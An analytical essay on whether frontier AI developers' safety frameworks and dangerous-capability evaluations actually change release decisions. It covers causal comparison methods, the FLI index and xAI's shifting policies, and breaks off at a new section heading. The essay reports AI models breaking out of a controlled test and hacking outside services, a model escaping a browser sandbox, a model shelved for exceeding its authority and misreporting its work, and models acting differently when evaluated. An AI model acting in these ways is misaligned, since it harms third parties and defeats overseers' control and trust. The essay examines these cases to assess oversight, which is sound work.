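# Comparing AI developers with and without safety frameworks to test whether evaluations affect releases

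## What is the comparison meant to show?

Since 2023, several of the companies that build the most capable AI models have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they test their models for severe risks and what they will do if a model reaches a stated level of danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Other developers release powerful models without one, or did until recently. If those developers launch sooner, with weaker safeguards or to a wider public, that might suggest that frameworks restrain the companies that have them. A known weakness of this inference is that companies with frameworks may differ from those without them in other ways too.

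### Frameworks, tests and thresholds

Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act with a high degree of autonomy. For each danger, the developer runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes them as structured tests of what a model can do in a given domain, followed by analysis of the results, and says they vary widely in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide. Many are rule-out tests, in which the developer sets tasks that any dangerous model should be able to complete. If the model fails them, the developer concludes that it does not yet pose that danger.

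A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that thresholds based on capability are practical because testers can measure what a model can do more easily than they can estimate how much harm it will cause. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that itself evaluates models, describes a basic structure that the policies share. Developers promise to check whether a model is approaching a threshold and, if it is, to tighten security around its weights (the trained model's parameters, which a thief could copy) and introduce measures at launch that reduce the risk of dangerous use.

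Promises like this are called if-then commitments. A typical one is that if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological or chemical weapon, then the developer will add enhanced security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. The promised response differs between companies. According to a table of frameworks compiled by Bengio and colleagues, version 1.1 of Meta's framework rules out release at the "high" level and stops development at the "critical" level, while version 2 of OpenAI's calls for safeguards and security controls at "high" and halts further development at "critical" until safeguards meet a stricter standard.

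Afterwards, the public mostly gets to read the system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer publishes with or after the release. Cards usually include the results of pre-release tests, some detail on how the developer trained the model, and its known limitations, but some developers leave the results out. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities but did not share the results, and that Amazon likewise reported red-teaming its Nova models (deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of them) without sharing what it found.

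Evaluation gating means making a release, or its terms, depend on test results. After training, testers compare the model's results with the developer's thresholds, and the launch goes ahead as planned only if the results fall below them. Otherwise the launch waits for better safeguards, goes to fewer users, or does not happen. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an unusually detailed description of such a procedure from Amazon's framework. The testing team reports any result over a threshold to the senior vice president for the model development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders then approve the mitigations before deployment and review the evaluation of the safeguards "as part of a go/no-go decision". The same assessment gave Amazon only 10% on whether the company has designated people who can advise and challenge management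 on such decisions, so Amazon has a gate on paper, but it is less clear who could block a release that executives wanted.

### Influence or ratification

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the value of an evaluation depends on whether its findings influence deployment decisions and safeguards. An outsider usually cannot tell whether they did. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, tests it in April, and launches it in May with a system card that reports no result over a threshold. Perhaps the executives would have delayed the launch if the April results had been worse. Or perhaps they fixed the May date in January and used the results to justify a decision already made, which is post hoc ratification. The card would read the same in both cases, because they differ only in how the developer would have responded to a bad result, and there was none.

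Even long study of a developer's documents may not show whether an evaluation affected a release. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a team of six spent about four person-months on a single safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which here means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The reviewers also read the company's framework and the model card, but they could not tell whether the safety case had played a part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research. This is not evidence of ratification. The company only clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft, so the reviewers may have lacked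 an internal memo that would have answered the question. But they also judged the safety case unusually explicit for a public justification of a frontier model, so the role of evaluations in other launches is probably harder to determine.

Outside testers do not fill the gap either. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often receive limited access to the model, limited information and little time. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models. Bengio and colleagues write that consequential release decisions "partially rely" on evaluations, but the phrase does not specify how much. They also write that no established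 mechanism exists for validating a developer's judgement of acceptable risk before release.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the first *International AI Safety Report*, described how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. This fits gating well, since the terms of release changed after a test result. But the account relies on the developers' own reports, and a company that expected the result could have built the extra filters months earlier and kept its launch date.

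OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a case of a safety check blocking a release. According to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the model's rollout on September 28, 2026 over safety concerns its researchers had voiced, and spoke of balancing the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. But the timeline does not connect the halt to a threshold in OpenAI's framework, and researchers' concerns could also stop a launch at a company without a framework.

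A developer can also delay a model without a bad test result. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". In this case, however, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

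The Tech Trenches newsletter essay *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The essay is openly hostile to the company's messaging, but it concedes that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had disclosed the delay in an October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also mentions that Anthropic is holding back the general release of some newer models until the classifiers that catch misuse improve. That hold is closer to gating because the release depends on a condition, although Anthropic alone decides when the condition is met.

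### Borrowing a counterfactual

To know whether a framework affected a given launch, we would have to see the same company make the same launch without the framework. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so the proposal is to use developers without a framework as a comparison group and treat their launches as a substitute for it.

The comparison covers timing, safeguards and access. Timing is the wait between the end of training and release. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm, such as refusal training, filters and usage monitoring. Access ranges from a few vetted partners to an open-weight release, where anyone can download, run and modify the model's parameters. If frameworks work through gating, developers that have one should on average wait longer, use stronger safeguards and give fewer people access. The three outcomes should be studied together because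 a developer can substitute one for another. For example, a developer with an alarming test result might keep its launch date but restrict access to vetted users, which a study of timing alone would miss.

Statisticians have a standard way to write down what such a comparison measures. Let $Y$ be one of the outcomes, say the number of days a developer waits before release. Let $D=1$ for a developer with a framework and $D=0$ for one without. Each developer has two potential outcomes, $Y(1)$, its wait if it has a framework, and $Y(0)$, its wait if it has none, and the world only ever reveals one of them. The notation $E[\,\cdot \mid D=1]$ means the average over developers that have a framework. Then

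$$E[Y\mid D=1]-E[Y\mid D=0]=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid D=1]+\big(E[Y(0)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]\big)$$

The left side is the observed gap between the two groups. The first term on the right is the effect of frameworks on the developers that have them. The term in large brackets is selection bias, the part of the gap that would exist even if neither group had a framework.

The observed wait is $Y(1)$ for developers with frameworks and $Y(0)$ for the others, so the gap on the left of the equation equals $E[Y(1)\mid D=1]-E[Y(0)\mid D=0]$. Subtracting $E[Y(0)\mid D=1]$, adding it back and grouping the terms gives the right side. This added term is the counterfactual, the average wait that developers with frameworks would have had without them. Because it cancels, the equation is true whatever the value of this term and requires no assumptions about AI companies. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023)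 calls the raw gap the *prima facie* causal effect, after the Latin for a first impression.

Comparing two groups can be misleading if they already differed. *Selection Bias and the Experimental Ideal* (Jakiela, 2025) illustrates this with a 2005 US health survey in which people rated their own health on a five-point scale. Those who had stayed in hospital in the previous six months reported worse health, averaging 3.21 compared with 3.93 for everyone else. This is probably because people go to hospital when they are already ill, not because hospitals damage health, so the two groups would have differed even without hospital care.

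Developers also choose whether to adopt a framework, and those that do may already have been larger or more cautious. *A First Course in Causal Inference* recommends a question that Dorn put to planners of such studies in 1953: how would one run the study as a controlled experiment? Here one would assign frameworks to developers at random. Because assignment would not depend on size or caution, both groups would, on average, have waited equally long without frameworks. The selection bias would then be zero, and the gap between the groups would equal the effect of the frameworks. Nobody has run that experiment, and without random assignment, the book warns, the bias can be arbitrarily large.

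### An invented example

In an invented example, developers with safety frameworks wait an average of 60 days between the end of training and release, and developers without them wait 20. The developers with frameworks would have waited 45 days even without them, because they have more lawyers, more customers to prepare and more to lose from a bad launch.

| Invented quantity | Calculation | Days |
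|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | 60 − 20 | 40 |
| Effect on developers with frameworks | 60 − 45 | 15 |
| Selection bias | 45 − 20 | 25 |

The frameworks added 15 days. Anyone who credited them with the whole 40 would overstate their effect more than two and a half times.

The calculation depends on the 45, the one figure that no record contains. If the true number were 60, the frameworks would have added nothing to the wait, and if it were 20, they would account for the whole gap. It could even be 70, meaning that frameworks shortened the wait by 10 days, since a company with a settled testing routine may release a model faster than one that improvises. Using the comparison group means assuming the missing figure is 20, which is right only if the two groups would have behaved alike without frameworks.

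### Reading a gap, or the lack of one

Even if developers with frameworks do launch later, with stronger safeguards and narrower access, selection bias might produce the whole pattern. And if the 15 days in the example were a real effect of the frameworks, they still would not show gating. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers test every new model for a fixed minimum period, perhaps 10 days at first and up to 90 later, before using it internally for anything else. A developer that applied such a rule to its launches would take longer than its rivals, but the minimum wait would be the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one. The wait would give testers time to find problems, but it would not show whether their findings could change the launch. Evidence of gating has to come from launches that turned out differently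 because of the evaluation results.

The absence of a gap is just as hard to interpret. In another invented case, both groups wait 30 days, but the developers with frameworks face stronger competition and would have waited only 15 days without their frameworks. The frameworks add 15 days, but the selection bias is minus 15 days, so the observed gap is zero.

The comparison could also miss an effect if companies influence each other. It assumes what *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) calls no interference, which here means that a developer's releases depend only on whether that developer has a framework. If developers without frameworks copy the safeguards of those that have them, the difference between the groups shrinks even though frameworks changed both.

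It is also possible that no model crossed a threshold in the period under study. Developers whose frameworks can block a release would then have had no reason to block one, and their launches would look like everyone else's. The tests might even have missed a dangerous model, since Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and behave differently. In either case, the launch record would not show what the developers would have done with a worse result.

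## Which developers have no safety framework?

In early June 2026, four of the nine leading developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had not published a safety framework. They were the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and the French company Mistral. A year earlier, xAI, which makes the Grok models, would also have been on the list because it had published only a draft.

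The list also depends on what counts as having a safety framework. A developer can publish a policy, run dangerous capability evaluations, or let the results decide a release, and it can do any one of these without the others. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a finished policy or published results, though an adviser said the company had run the evaluations. A developer can also publish a policy and then release a model that does not meet its requirements. Outsiders can rarely tell whether evaluation results decided a release, but they can see whether a company has published a policy. A comparison therefore has to start by sorting developers by whether they have published one, even though publication is the least important of the three.

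### How the index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the index twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. They relied mainly on system cards, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

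Seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, then graded the companies from A+ to F against fixed standards. Each expert graded the domains they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades within each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

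Anthropic received a B- on safety frameworks, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. xAI, which has a framework, is therefore one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have none, and five steps below Anthropic. The reviewers credited Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with having dedicated safety teams. They criticised xAI for having no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body.

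The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. This could bias a comparison between developers with and without frameworks. Companies that disclose more may be more likely both to write a framework and to publish a long system card, in which case companies without frameworks would look less tested than they are.

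The overall grades also include matters unrelated to testing, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute gives OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C in one place and a C+ in another. The record of what each company reported is more useful here than the grades, but it covers only nine companies and leaves out others that have frameworks, such as Amazon.

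### What each developer reported testing

The index lists the tests that each company reported for its flagship model, usually in a system card. The table below condenses the entries for three areas. Google DeepMind's "alert threshold" is a warning level below its capability thresholds.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattacks | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Expert red-teaming, virology tasks, DNA tasks. Could not be confident that the model was below its threshold for known weapons, so required strong safeguards | Exploit-writing tasks and a simulated attack on a corporate network. Similar to the previous model | Capability trends and staff experience. Below threshold |
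| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Laboratory troubleshooting, protein and DNA design. "High", below "critical" | Hacking challenges, simulated networks, vulnerability research. "High", below "critical" | Debugging and engineering tasks. Below "high" |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Question sets and expert-designed attack scenarios. Below alert threshold | Hacking challenges. Reached alert threshold, but not the capability threshold | Research engineering tasks. Below alert threshold |
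| Meta, Muse Spark | Laboratory debugging and scientific tasks. "High" before safeguards, "moderate or lower" after | Hacking challenges and social engineering. "Moderate" | Research and engineering tasks. "Moderate or lower" risk of losing control |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Knowledge and laboratory benchmarks. No risk level | Two benchmarks. No risk level | Nothing reported |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Evaluations mentioned, without details | One benchmark score, not presented as a risk assessment | Nothing reported |
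| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Cloud's Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | Nothing reported | Nothing reported | Nothing reported |

The four companies with the highest framework grades reported tests in every area, and the four without a framework reported almost nothing. xAI falls in between. It published scores for Grok 4.1 but assigned the model no risk level, so readers cannot tell what score the company would have considered dangerous. Meta did assign a risk level to Muse Spark and, by its own account, followed an if-then commitment. It could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological threat, so it rated the model "high", added safeguards and then judged the remaining risk acceptable for release.

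Companies listed as "nothing reported" may still have tested their models, since only Z.ai among the four without a framework answered the institute's survey. The leading companies' reporting also has gaps. None of them reported a human uplift trial for its flagship. These trials are controlled experiments on whether people do better at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. Anthropic had run them for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also based its judgement about AI research partly on the impressions of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees its framework.

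### Who could stop a release

The reviewers found little in any of the five frameworks that would force a company to act on a bad test result. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews test results. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment decisions. Future of Life Institute staff report that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger level.

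A developer with a framework has written down some rule that outsiders can compare with what it later does, but it may not let evaluations decide its releases. A company without a framework might still have a cautious executive who stops launches, but outsiders would have no stated rule to check those decisions against.

### xAI's successive policies

xAI has been on both sides of the line, and its documents show how much the word "framework" can cover. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, it joined other developers in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. As Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the signatories promised to disclose what their models can do and to be open about their risk assessments. On 10 February 2025, xAI published a draft risk management framework and said that it would release an updated version within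 three months. It missed that deadline by about as long again, and published the finished policy in August.

xAI's draft included example thresholds for scores on capability tests. In August, xAI replaced these with two limits on how a released model behaves. The model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and it should lie on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers without that pressure.

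Neither limit is a capability threshold. A model could become far better at virology without crossing either, if it kept refusing restricted queries. This makes some sense for biology, where xAI already accepted that its model was highly capable, so the important question was whether the safeguards would hold. The limit on lying is harder to defend, because a model could contradict its own stated beliefs 49% of the time and still meet it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which came out with the August policy, reported a rate of 43% on MASK, so the company's flagship already met the limit.

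xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December and written partly to comply with a new California law, kept both numbers. But it described them as thresholds that xAI "may utilize", and it contained a broad exception. xAI wrote that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. Its example was a model with a high risk of malicious cyber use that might still be worth giving to trusted users if it helped defenders more than attackers.

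The index's reviewers objected that no procedure connected a breach of xAI's thresholds to a deployment decision, which left the thresholds "effectively non-binding". The release of Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, supports their objection. xAI released it about a week after publishing the August policy, with a card that reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9% on MASK, above the policy's limit. The company argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Those may be reasonable grounds for thinking the release was safe, but the policy made no exception for weaker or more specialised models, and xAI did not acknowledge the breach.

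On 30 June 2026, four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, xAI replaced the policy again. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It calls evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". That alone would only require xAI to run the tests, whatever the results, but the company also commits to releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If more needs to be done, possible responses include limiting full access to trusted partners or repeating the assessment.

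This is the clearest link between testing and release that xAI has published, and it answers part of the reviewers' criticism. However, xAI has dropped both numerical limits. It refers to "risk tiers" without describing them, and says that the final decision reflects an overall judgement of the evidence, without naming the person or body that makes it. It commits to a full risk assessment only once a year, and says that it "may" run smaller evaluations at other times, such as when it releases an updated model. Outsiders were able to show that xAI broke its 2025 rule with Grok Code Fast 1. The 2026 rule is stricter, but an outsider would struggle to show that xAI had broken it.

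### Did xAI test Grok 4 before its launch?

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, after missing the deadline for its safety policy and before finishing the policy. Samuel Marks of Anthropic publicly called the launch "reckless" and wrote that other developers do at least something to assess safety before deployment, whereas xAI does not. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticized it publicly, complaining that there was no information about any safety tests and saying it was unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He pointed out that developers including DeepSeek customarily publish system cards, which suggests that in July 2025 DeepSeek, despite having no framework, was disclosing more than xAI.

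Nolan reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X to deny the claim that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but gave no results. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, likewise reports that he called it "false" to suggest that xAI had done no such evaluations.

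xAI probably ran some tests and did not publish them. The evidence for the tests is the word of one adviser, who had an interest in defending the company. But he was in a position to know, while the critics had evidence only that xAI had published nothing. It is less certain that the tests came before the launch. Al-Sibai concluded at the time that it was impossible to say, and the model card published in August does not settle the question, because xAI reported results for the versions it was then offering customers and did not say when it had run the tests.

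On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, xAI reported scores of 60% and 71% for two versions of Grok 4, against 22.1% for human experts. Those results would have given a cautious developer reason to pause. xAI called the model's biology skills its area of highest concern and described filters that block requests related to biological weapons. If xAI had similar figures before the July launch, its tests had identified a serious danger, and the important question is whether the filters were in place by then. If it ran the tests later, they could not have influenced the launch.

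### Chinese rules

Three of the four companies without a framework are Chinese, and Chinese law imposes checks on them regardless of company policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary for its reviewers, national regulations, including 2023 interim measures on generative AI, require companies to register their algorithms with the authorities and complete a security assessment before deployment. Companies must also label AI-generated content, record where their training data came from, and meet requirements on what a model should refuse to do. Regulators can fine a company up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend the service or revoke its licence.

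A separate national standard explains how to carry out the security assessment. It is only a recommendation, but regulators refer to it when they judge whether a company has met its legal duties, so most companies have good reason to follow it.

Unlike its own framework, this is a barrier to release that a company cannot waive, but it covers different dangers. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the severe risks that frameworks address, or sets out how to assess them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists models that could help develop biological or chemical weapons, deceive people or replicate themselves, but the evaluation it would require for such capabilities concerns only cyberattacks. Shenzhen's local rule requiring advance assessment of high-risk applications does not apply to Z.ai, which is based in Beijing, or to DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud,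 which are in Zhejiang province. National policy guidance mentions nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and recommends regular safety testing, but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

The institute suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because their government expects them to follow regulations and official guidance instead. If so, a missing framework is weak evidence of how careful a company is. But some of the institute's reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. Both views can be right, since the state may check a model's content and data thoroughly while nobody checks whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

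The Chinese developers are therefore not an unregulated comparison group. If the security assessment took 30 days, for example, a Chinese company might wait as long to launch as an American company with a framework, and the comparison would not reveal the delay the framework had caused. Differences in safeguards could also mislead if Chinese models refused some requests because the law required it. A study that used DeepSeek's launches to estimate how Anthropic would release models without a framework would be comparing two sets of rules.

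### A classification by developer and date

The table below assigns each developer a class for a stated period, rather than a yes or no. Entries for companies other than xAI describe their position on 3 June 2026, the institute's cutoff date for evidence.

| Developer and period | What it had published | What linked results to release | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, June 2026 | Framework, with test results in three areas | Risk levels with planned responses, though weaker pledges to pause | Framework |
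| xAI, before 10 February 2025 | No policy or test results, only its signature on the Seoul commitments | Nothing public | No framework |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Draft policy, no test results | Example thresholds, not yet in force | Draft only |
| xAI, August 2025 to 29 June 2026 | Framework, with some biology, chemistry and cyber results | Two numerical limits, one of which it broke within about a week | Weak framework |
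| xAI, from 30 June 2026 | New framework without numerical limits | Release only if xAI judges the risk acceptable | Framework, hard to check |
| Z.ai, June 2026 | No policy, one cyber benchmark score | Chinese security assessment | No framework, state checks |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, June 2026 | No policy or dangerous capability results for their flagships | Chinese security assessment | No framework, state checks |
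| Mistral, June 2026 | No policy or dangerous capability results for its flagship | Nothing of its own, though EU law applies | No framework |

A study should classify each launch by the developer's framework status on that date, because the status can change between models. Grok 4, launched in July 2025, falls under "draft only", while Grok 4.1, whose card dates from November 2025, falls under "weak framework". Counting both as launches with a framework would treat Grok 4 as covered by a policy that came after it.

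Any finding should also be checked against the borderline classifications. If developers with frameworks appear to wait longer before release, the researcher should repeat the calculation with xAI's later launches moved to the other group, and again without the Chinese companies. If the gap disappeared after either change, it would depend on how the researcher had sorted a few companies. Without the Chinese companies, the group without frameworks would also be very small, consisting in this table of Mistral and xAI's launches before August 2025.

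## Do developers without frameworks release models sooner?

Public records don't show whether developers without frameworks release models sooner, because developers almost never say when they finished training a model. Outsiders can see when a model came out, when its safety report followed, and which delays the company announced. In mid-2025, when xAI had only a draft framework, it was slower than its rivals to report on its tests. The best-documented safety delays in 2026 were at OpenAI, which has had a framework since 2023. But accidents during OpenAI's own research partly explain those delays, and a company without a framework might have reacted the same way.

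### Three measures of speed

The most direct measure is the number of days from the end of training to release. Few of these figures are public, but OpenAI disclosed one for GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022 and came out about seven months later, in March 2023. That was a long wait, and OpenAI did not yet have a framework. It published its first version in December 2023, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

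The end of training is also hard to define. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text, then refine it, often through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. In November 2026, Elon Musk wrote that "training (aka pre-training)" was finished for xAI's next model, according to The News (*Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*). Reinforcement learning was still under way, and he planned a limited rollout later that week. The wait before that rollout would include all the reinforcement learning if measured from the end of pre-training, but would last a few days at most if measured from the end of reinforcement learning.

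A second measure is the documentation lag, the number of days from a model's release to its safety report. This is easy to calculate for Anthropic or OpenAI, but DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had reported no dangerous capability results for their flagship models by June 2026, so their lags have no end date. A study that dropped those models would make developers without frameworks look quicker to report than they are. It should instead treat each of these lags as censored, which means recording the number of days so far as a minimum. The result also depends on what counts as a safety report. If DeepSeek publishes a technical paper on launch day, its lag is zero if that paper counts, and otherwise continues until DeepSeek publishes a report that does.

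The third measure is delays that developers attribute to safety. Outsiders learn of these only if the company had announced a launch date or decides to tell them. A company that has promised to hold back dangerous models has a reason to publicise a safety delay, because it shows the company keeping its promise, while one that made no such promise could delay a model over safety and say nothing. Counting announced delays will therefore probably make developers with frameworks look more cautious, even if both groups behave alike.

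### Two periods compared

The 2025 rows in this table give the lag between launch and safety report. The 2026 rows record delays to the launch itself.

| Model | Framework at the time | Launch | Lag or delay | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Yes | 22 May 2025 | Report the same day | None needed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 25 March 2025, as an experimental version | Report about three weeks later | The model was still experimental |
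| Grok 4 | Draft only | 9 July 2025 | Report 42 days later, on 20 August | No reply to press questions |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 7 August 2025 | Report the same day | None needed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | From 3 September 2026 | Launch 27 days after OpenAI's first public warning about the model | Stronger safeguards against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | Planned for October 2026, then shelved | Successor came out on 17 November | Fell short on staying within its authority and reporting its work |
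| Grok 4.7 | Yes, but hard to check | Due in September 2026 | "A few more days" | A training penalty that probably made the model give up too early |
| Grok 4.8 | Yes, but hard to check | Still unreleased on 10 November 2026 | "Some extra time" | New software |

In mid-2025 the three developers with finished frameworks took about a week on average to publish a report, while xAI took six weeks. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, noticed that the model card was missing the day after the launch. This pattern would be expected if frameworks made developers more careful, but xAI is the only company in the comparison without a finished framework. It had also made fewer promises about reporting. Nolan notes that several leading developers agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on any major model more powerful than the existing state of the art, and that xAI did not publicly join them.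 The difference in lags could come from that pledge instead of from frameworks.

By the second period xAI had a framework too, so the 2026 rows don't allow a comparison of the two groups. They are more useful for studying why companies with frameworks hold models back.

### Late reports and shorter tests

The documentation lag for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends heavily on which launch one counts. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 and published its model card in mid-April. It argued that the March version was experimental and that a card would come with general availability, which it declared in June. By that standard, the card was about two months early. But the March date is better for a study of safety, because people were already using the model and it could already cause harm.

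OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it launched in April 2025. It said that the model was not at the frontier and did not need a separate card. This was arguably consistent with the White House pledge, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art. Still, a developer with a framework released a widely used model without a report, while xAI did eventually publish one for Grok 4. If GPT-4.1 were counted, OpenAI's lag between release and report would have no end date.

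The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

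If the report was right, OpenAI tested for longest before it had a framework, and adopting one did not preserve the long testing period. This does not show that the framework sped up its launches, because competition had also grown and automated tests may find in days what people once took months to find. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. Testing can therefore overlap with training, so a model that launches soon after training may have been through more tests than the short wait suggests.

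### OpenAI's summer of pauses

Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers for any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run for longer.

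On 6 August, while still tightening these controls, OpenAI concluded from testing that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. The next day OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security controls. It also added monitoring to every use of the model with tools. Axios, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), also reported that the company was expanding its safety tests.

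OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to write attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Astra also built an attack that broke out of a web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections, which it now considered good enough for launch.

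This is stronger evidence that evaluations affect releases than most launches provide. OpenAI set the threshold before the test, announced the result within a day, and changed its work in response. But it announced the critical rating and its decision that the safeguards were sufficient in the same post, two days before the rollout began. Outsiders never saw a period in which Astra had the rating and OpenAI withheld it because the safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI may therefore have decided to release Astra first and used the evaluation to justify that decision afterward. Because it had not announced a launch date, outsiders also cannot tell whether it changed one.

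OpenAI's explanations of the two-week training pause differ slightly. On 18 August it named both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible critical rating as reasons for slowing down. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company insisted the new measures were more than a reaction to the breach. But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to harden its systems. The incident probably caused that pause, and the test result then led to extra restrictions on Astra.

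Other evidence also suggests that the framework played a limited part in halting training. In August, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools, and said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. The new monitoring used substantial computing power, roughly a fifth as much as the activity it monitored. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements.

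### The September pause

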